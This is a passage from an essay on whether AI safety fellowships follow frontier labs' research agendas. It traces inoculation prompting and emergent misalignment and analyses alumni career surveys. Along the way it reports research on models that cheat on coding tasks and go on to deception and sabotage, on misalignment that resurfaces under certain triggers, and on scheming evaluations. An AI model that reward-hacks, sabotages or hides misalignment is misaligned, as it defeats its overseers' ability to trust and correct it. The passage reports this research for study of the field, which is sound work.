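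| Writing persuasive replies | Insulting Reddit comments | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

Instructions that brought out the fault most strongly before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the group could measure this. The method could be sensitive to wording, and changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. The method also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request.

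This paper's statement of contributions is unusually detailed but doesn't identify the source of the main idea. Wichers developed the method for choosing prompts, Ebtekar developed the theory, and three MATS fellows developed a proof of concept. When the group discovered that Tan's team was testing the same idea, Tan suggested the name. In their post on Anthropic's blog on 16 October, Wichers and colleagues credit Tan's group with parallel work and describe their own as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

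Both groups connect the method to the control from February 2025. They also cite the Anthropic fellows' work on persona vectors, first posted in July, which included a version of the method that adds the unwanted trait to a model's internal activity during training instead of asking for it in words. Anthropic's program was therefore already close to the idea before October. Anthropic would probably have had the method at about the same time without Tan's group, but it is much less clear that it would have without the emergent misalignment paper.

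SPAR, a smaller program, also played a part. Wichers and colleagues adapted their divisor problems from a project by Ariana Azarbal, Cloud and others, which Tan and colleagues identify as research from SPAR's spring 2025 cohort. Azarbal later co-wrote the Wichers paper through MATS. In both groups, former fellows and mentees carried a question from one project to the next. Agendas followed mentors here, as the mentor reading predicts, but they also followed the people doing the experiments.

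### From experiment to Claude

Anthropic used inoculation in its study of cheating on coding tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the deception and sabotage that otherwise followed. Strict warnings against cheating made both worse. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

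According to The Decoder, Anthropic said it was already using the technique to train Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating goes unnoticed. This is the only one of the three ideas with a public report of production use. That use began at most about ten months after the emergent misalignment paper and two months after the two inoculation papers, and possibly sooner, since "already" gives no start date. A company can quickly test an instruction in its training prompts, and Anthropic researchers were advising one of the projects.

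The two October papers alone would not have justified this use, because both tested only supervised training, in which a model copies examples, and Anthropic needed the method for reinforcement learning. Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Wichers and others had published a version for reinforcement learning that same month and reported that it could reduce cheating. Anthropic's study went further and showed that the method also affected broader misalignment in realistic coding environments.

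The table sets out how far each idea got and when. A dash means that no example seems to be public.

| Idea | First public version | Lab citation | Lab replication or extension | Production use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025, Truthful AI and collaborators | June 2025, OpenAI | June 2025, OpenAI; by December 2025, Anthropic | Not applicable, as it is a fault to prevent |
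| Subliminal learning | July 2025, Anthropic fellows, Truthful AI and others | Anthropic co-wrote the paper | – | – |
| Inoculation prompting | February 2025 as a control; October 2025 as a method | October 2025, by Anthropic's advisers to the fellows | By December 2025, Anthropic | By December 2025, Anthropic |

Emergent misalignment also helped to find faults in models that companies use internally. Evans gives the example, from the first half of 2026, of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which answer every request so that staff can measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies.

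### Do labs set the agenda by choosing what to adopt?

A defender of the extension reading can accept all these dates and still argue that the labs set the agenda by choosing among outside ideas, even if they come up with few ideas themselves. On this view, outsiders produce far more ideas than anyone can pursue, and an idea becomes important once a lab picks it up.

Inoculation prompting had several alternatives. In October 2024, Cloud and others proposed gradient routing, which confines an unwanted trait to one part of the network during training. In July 2025, another group, including Marks, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, proposed removing unwanted concepts from a model's internal activity while it trains. David Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn published defenses against emergent misalignment in August. There seems to be no public report of a frontier lab using any of these methods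 in a released model.

That doesn't prove that the labs ignored them. A lab may have tested a method and found that it worked poorly, or adopted it without saying so. Those three lab researchers co-wrote the concept-removal work, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly knew about it. Inoculation also has a practical advantage, which Wichers and colleagues point out, in that it requires only a change to the prompts. Gradient routing requires a change to the training procedure. A preference for the simpler method would explain Anthropic's choice without any wish to steer the field. The outside ideas that labs did ignore are probably ones that few people have heard of, so case histories of famous papers would miss them.

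Adoption affects who gets credit. The Decoder describes inoculation as a method Anthropic developed from its own earlier research, and mentions neither Truthful AI nor the Center on Long-Term Risk. The omission may be the outlet's own, since the fellows' post on Anthropic's blog credited Tan's group by name. But a donor or student who learned of the method from the news would conclude that it came from Anthropic, and might give money or time accordingly.

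The argument's weak point is that outsiders didn't wait for a lab's approval. Truthful AI had extended its finding to new models by April 2025, and the MATS fellows released their datasets in the same month as OpenAI's study. Subliminal learning has no known production use, yet at least six papers on it appeared between June and October 2026. Anthropic's name on the original paper and its publication in *Nature* may have helped.

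The labs have had a clearer influence on which questions researchers ask next. After OpenAI reported its persona features, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues investigated where such features come from, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They describe the persona account as a leading explanation of emergent misalignment. In four open models, strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found stories about villains and domination. A nonprofit identified the phenomenon, but these university researchers tested a lab's explanation of it. OpenAI could propose that explanation early because it had access to GPT-4o's internals.

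Outsiders have also begun to question how the labs use these ideas. Evans's team tested inoculation, in which training prompts supply an innocent explanation for bad behavior. The models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a question resembled the training data. In a related experiment, a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and poisonous seafood recipes gave sensible advice on making money quickly. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A company that relies on standard tests could therefore wrongly conclude that it had removed the misalignment.

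Tan and Maxime Riché's SPAR project in spring 2026 looked for faults in the same technique. A 2026 discussion of an Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, still lists inoculation among the general methods labs will need. If Anthropic changed its practice because of the outside criticism, that would be stronger evidence of outside influence than its adoption of the technique, because its own fellows were already developing it.

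## What surveys and career records show about where fellows go

Minh Le went from the Anthropic fellowship to a full-time job at Anthropic, as the extension reading predicts. Daniel Tan, a former MATS fellow, looked for faults in an Anthropic technique while working at a nonprofit, which fits the independence reading better. Surveys and career records give some idea of which path is more common, but most count jobs without recording what people work on.

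### How many stay in AI safety

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the broadest set of records, covering 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programs. The table compares it with the programs' own published figures.

| Source | People covered | How the data were gathered | Share in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 647 participants and alumni of nine programs | LinkedIn profiles, coded informally | About 80% |
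| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts | Survey with a 46% response rate | 78% |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni | Survey of volunteers | From 50% to over 80%, depending on the cohort |
| MATS, call for applications | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Not stated | 80% |
| LASR Labs, call for applications | Alumni of previous cohorts | Not stated | 90% |

Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgment to decide which jobs counted as AI safety. The LinkedIn profiles include people who were still in a program and may well have been counted as working in the field. They leave out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship, and people who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to mention it. Both problems would make the figure too high.

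Clay's choice of programs makes the data less useful for judging lab influence. About a third of the profiles come from MATS, and another third come from AI policy or journalism programs, such as GovAI and Tarbell. The sample excludes Astra, LASR Labs, SPAR and Anthropic's program. Clay found that nonprofits employ most of the alumni who are still in AI safety, but a sample with many policy fellows and none from a lab's own program would probably lean toward nonprofits anyway.

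The 2024 MATS survey is the easiest to interpret because MATS published the response rate. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among everyone surveyed would be 36% if all the non-respondents had left the field and 90% if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but the share is probably below 78% because the survey is biased toward successful alumni. MATS (2026) suggests using a later survey with the same bias only as an upper bound.

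MATS has also been inconsistent about whom its advertised 80% covers. Its call for the winter 2026 cohort limited the figure to people who had graduated before 2025. Its summer 2026 call applied the figure to alumni in general, and a later notice restored the limit. The limit excludes everyone who finished during the program's fastest growth.

LASR Labs does not explain how it arrived at its 90% figure. It says its alumni work at places including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, OpenAI's dangerous capabilities team and Coefficient Giving. It also says that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors. If so, some researchers stay on the same agendas after the fellowship ends, as the mentor reading predicts.

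### How many join the labs

In its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% of previous fellows had received a full-time offer. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, it said that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full time on AI safety. The first figure counts offers and the second counts fellows who joined, so they don't show that hiring has fallen. If the offer rate stayed at 40%, a 35% hiring rate would mean that about seven in eight fellows who received offers accepted them.

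The program is therefore a major route into the company. An Anthropic employee wrote in August 2025 that the program and MATS were probably the main sources of recruits for Anthropic's safety roles. Still, almost two-thirds of fellows had not joined Anthropic. The company says it has helped many of them work on safety elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

There is no comparable figure for MATS. Its call for the winter 2026 cohort mentions more than 200 alumni at organizations that include three frontier labs, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits, but it doesn't count the labs separately. The write-up of the 2025 survey doesn't provide a reliable figure either, because its figures on lab employment conflict with its summary.

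MATS followed up with fellows about five months after its 2024 extension phase, and 18 of the 36 responded. According to MATS, most fellows had aimed for a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person had joined a lab in a non-safety technical role. About six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, and three had no work.

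Five months may have been too short. The MATS account of that extension quotes Sara Price, who later joined Anthropic, worked on Petri, and now mentors fellows there. Price's career also shows how a program can affect a lab's agenda years later, since a former fellow now helps decide which projects new fellows can choose from.

Few alumni seem to work on making models more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though some may have worked in policy or security. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS first listed five such alumni by role, then corrected the number to three, two of whom had responded too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them combined this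 with alignment work. The third was in an incubator for safety startups. Including all three would raise the share to about 4%.

These figures partly address the worry that fellowships train people to build more powerful AI. They are less useful for judging who sets the alignment agenda, because that depends more on how many alumni work on the labs' safety teams, a number Clay's published results don't include.

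### What mentors gain

The best evidence on mentors' motives dates from early 2024. MATS asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort what they had gained. The most common answers were helping new researchers, getting experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. But many fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than a ten-week program could deliver.

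Mentoring also took time from the mentors' own research. For 95% of them, time spent on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. This is evidence against the idea that mentors use fellows simply as cheap labor, because a mentor with that motive should expect another fellow to save time. But the trade-off may have changed since 2024, as fellows now have larger computing budgets and better AI tools.

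Some mentors did benefit directly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, said that an earlier cohort led to the hiring of a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda. Adrià Garriga-Alonso made progress on ideas that he thought were important but hadn't had time for. Another mentor credited MATS with a line of research on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its internal activity. In each case the fellows advanced a particular researcher's ideas, as the mentor reading predicts.

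MATS has good reason to accommodate its mentors. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, wrote in the comments on Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that "mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client". MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. MATS decides which mentors to invite, but because they are scarce volunteers, it can't easily ask them to supervise research that doesn't interest them.

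### How the prospect of a job can steer a topic

Fellows who want a job at a lab have a reason to choose projects its teams need, because a team can then see how well they do the kind of work it hires people for. If many fellows choose this way, a cohort's research will move toward the lab's interests even if the lab gives no instructions.

In its fellowship advertisement, Anthropic seeks people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and says that strong performance may indicate a good fit, though it doesn't guarantee offers. MATS fellows also have career reasons to please a mentor. In the 2025 survey, 30 alumni said MATS had strengthened their résumé and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. MATS's summary describes connections and credentials as more important than skills, but better research or technical skills was the most common answer in its own count, with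 32 mentions.

Competition for jobs makes these incentives stronger. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Programs also respond to employers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders to learn how programs could better prepare people for work in the field. The interviewees came from think tanks, nonprofits and government as well as the labs.

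In August 2025, a critic argued that two papers from Anthropic's fellowship program, including one on training models without human labels, weren't primarily about safety. One researcher who defended the papers' supervisors acknowledged that junior people who want a job can't necessarily be expected to stand up to a more experienced mentor when they disagree. Another defender thought it acceptable for about one project in six to end up outside safety, since research often changes direction.

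Fellows who hope to work outside the labs, at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute for example, have just as much reason to choose topics that interest those employers. One MATS mentor saw a more general problem in that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. This mentor had started selecting people who seemed comfortable producing little. Career incentives may therefore favor quick experiments over slow theoretical work as much as they favor labs over other employers.

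People who already like a lab's research are more likely to want a job there, so fellows' research interests can also affect where they want to work. One could test whether the prospect of a job affects their choice of topic by comparing fellows who have a job to return to with fellows who are looking for one. If it does, the second group should choose projects closer to the work of their mentors' teams. None of these surveys includes that comparison.

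### The argument over recruitment

Critics have objected for years that fellowships help frontier labs recruit. In 2024, MATS asked fellows which organizations they wanted at its career fair, and the 23 who answered most often chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A critic who works in AI policy asked whether the best use of such a program was "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs" (frontier labs). They argued that labs can already attract and pay for technical talent, whereas governance is short of people. MATS could also change what its fellows want, since it chooses the mentors and strongly influences who applies.

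MATS replied that it had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring but that few were available. It also argued that most fellows wanted to reduce the risks of AI, since mentors had given the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to that goal. Another commenter found this unconvincing because many of those mentors worked at labs themselves.

MATS then published a breakdown of the scores by the mentor's employer. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% (probably only five people out of eight) had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. A 5 meant the fellow might switch to other work if safety became too inconvenient. Lab mentors gave an average score of 7.3 and other mentors 8.0. MATS said lab mentors might be stricter judges, might have had more fellows with low commitment, or both. If lab mentors did have more of these fellows, the people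 most easily swayed by a good job were already working with the labs.

Neel Nanda, who acknowledged being biased as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the fellows' preference for labs. Nanda argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team, that some research requires direct access to frontier models, and that labs are good places to learn engineering. Nanda agreed that fellows joining capabilities teams would be bad.

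This is a good defense of lab jobs, but it doesn't show that the research agenda is independent. If the best alignment work has to happen inside labs, fellowships may be right to supply them with staff, but they would still be extensions of the labs.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in late 2025 that a program that measures its success by placements will drift toward producing machine learning engineers, because the organizations that want them have the most money. Habryka also said that by the end of the program, half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disputed that but agreed that many mentors now care more about carrying out research than about strategy, and called this "a feature, not a bug". Someone who had been a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 thought Habryka was partly right, but said most of the fellows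 they met were very concerned about the risk.

Kidd's answer matters because people who are good at carrying out research but have few views of their own on strategy will depend more on mentors, inside or outside the labs, to choose the questions. Kidd expects the balance to shift again as AI takes over more of the experimental work and strategic judgment becomes more valuable.

### Organizations that alumni founded

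The strongest evidence against the recruitment criticism is that some alumni start organizations instead of joining labs. MATS says that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs. Founders can choose their own questions, within what funders and customers will pay for, and can hire others to work on them.

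Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, said in the 2024 alumni survey that Apollo would not exist without MATS. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 both include results from Apollo's tests. Apollo advised against releasing the early version of Opus 4 it had tested, so although its work is useful to the labs, it isn't simply carrying out their plans.

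Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network as it trains. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics about how models with many equivalent settings learn. Jesse Hoogland, one of its founders, was more cautious than Hobbhahn about MATS's role. Hoogland thought something like this agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Labs disclose little about their training, so their adoption of Timaeus's work would be much harder to see than in Apollo's case.

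The survey doesn't include who mentored either founder, so we can't tell from it whether their agendas departed from their mentors' work. But Hoogland was a MATS mentor by winter 2023–24, and Apollo now has two streams of its own in the program. New fellows can therefore choose agendas that earlier fellows helped establish outside the labs. This supports the independence reading better than a job title does, because these founders influence which questions other people work on.

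Alumni can still be closely linked to labs, as in the case of a third organization, Decode Research. A fellow from the 2024 extension co-founded it, and its site, Neuronpedia, is valuable partly because it makes Anthropic's circuit tracing easier to use.

New organizations can also depend on labs as customers. Habryka predicted that young people encouraged to found companies would often end up selling training environments to the labs, which might speed up AI progress. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the market was new and that he expected many more within a year or two.

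Kidd thinks the field creates too few organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders, which drives potential founders away. Kidd co-founded a program and acknowledges in the post having an interest in this conclusion. MATS has since added its track for founders, so a larger share of future alumni may start organizations.

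### The missing comparison group

None of these figures shows what fellows would have done without a program. People who get into a selective fellowship are talented and already interested in AI safety, so many would probably have found work in the field anyway. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 talent programs, including MATS, SPAR, Astra, LASR Labs and the Anthropic program. None had published a comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two had published the response rates for their outcome surveys.

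MATS has asked participants to estimate the program's effect. When the winter 2023–24 program began, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done it with one. About 21% said they would have worked on something else at a technology company. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining those two answers makes the result hard to interpret, since "possibly" is a weak claim. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which Thomas-Walters takes as a sign that many were determined enough to enter the field by another route.

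Even a real job placement may not add anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that the field grows only if the fellow would not have got there without the program and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise, the program has only affected who got the job. It may still have helped by getting someone into the field sooner or saving an employer a search, but these benefits are different from the one a placement rate implies.

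Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Let *X* be an applicant's score, *c* the cutoff for acceptance, and *Y* the outcome, such as whether the person works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The effect of the program at the cutoff is

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

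or the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average just below it. This works if applicants on either side are otherwise nearly the same. Selection does seem noisy enough for that. MATS found that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows.

The method would need changes to work for MATS, because each stream ranks its own applicants and there is no single cutoff. The waiting list would be a simpler comparison group. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the waiting list. If around 80% of people in both groups ended up in AI safety, a study of that size could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 percentage points or more. It would also have to account for people who later got in from the waiting list. Thomas-Walters recommends combining several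 cohorts or programs, which would give a more precise answer.

One commenter objected that programs exist mainly for their few best participants, who are never close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and comparing applicants near the cutoff would not show how much the top fellows gain.

Kidd objected mainly to another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows partly at random. Kidd argued that MATS is trying to speed up talented people's careers, that time is short, and that mentors won't accept fellows they didn't choose. These are fair reasons not to randomize, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail but never published the evaluations.

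Even that study would measure careers, not research agendas. To find out whether fellowships change who sets the research questions, researchers would also have to compare what accepted and waitlisted applicants were studying a year or two later, and who had proposed those topics. If the accepted group worked on lab agendas much more often, that would be far better evidence for the extension reading than any hiring rate.

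After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, released an impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was also working on an updated impact analysis.
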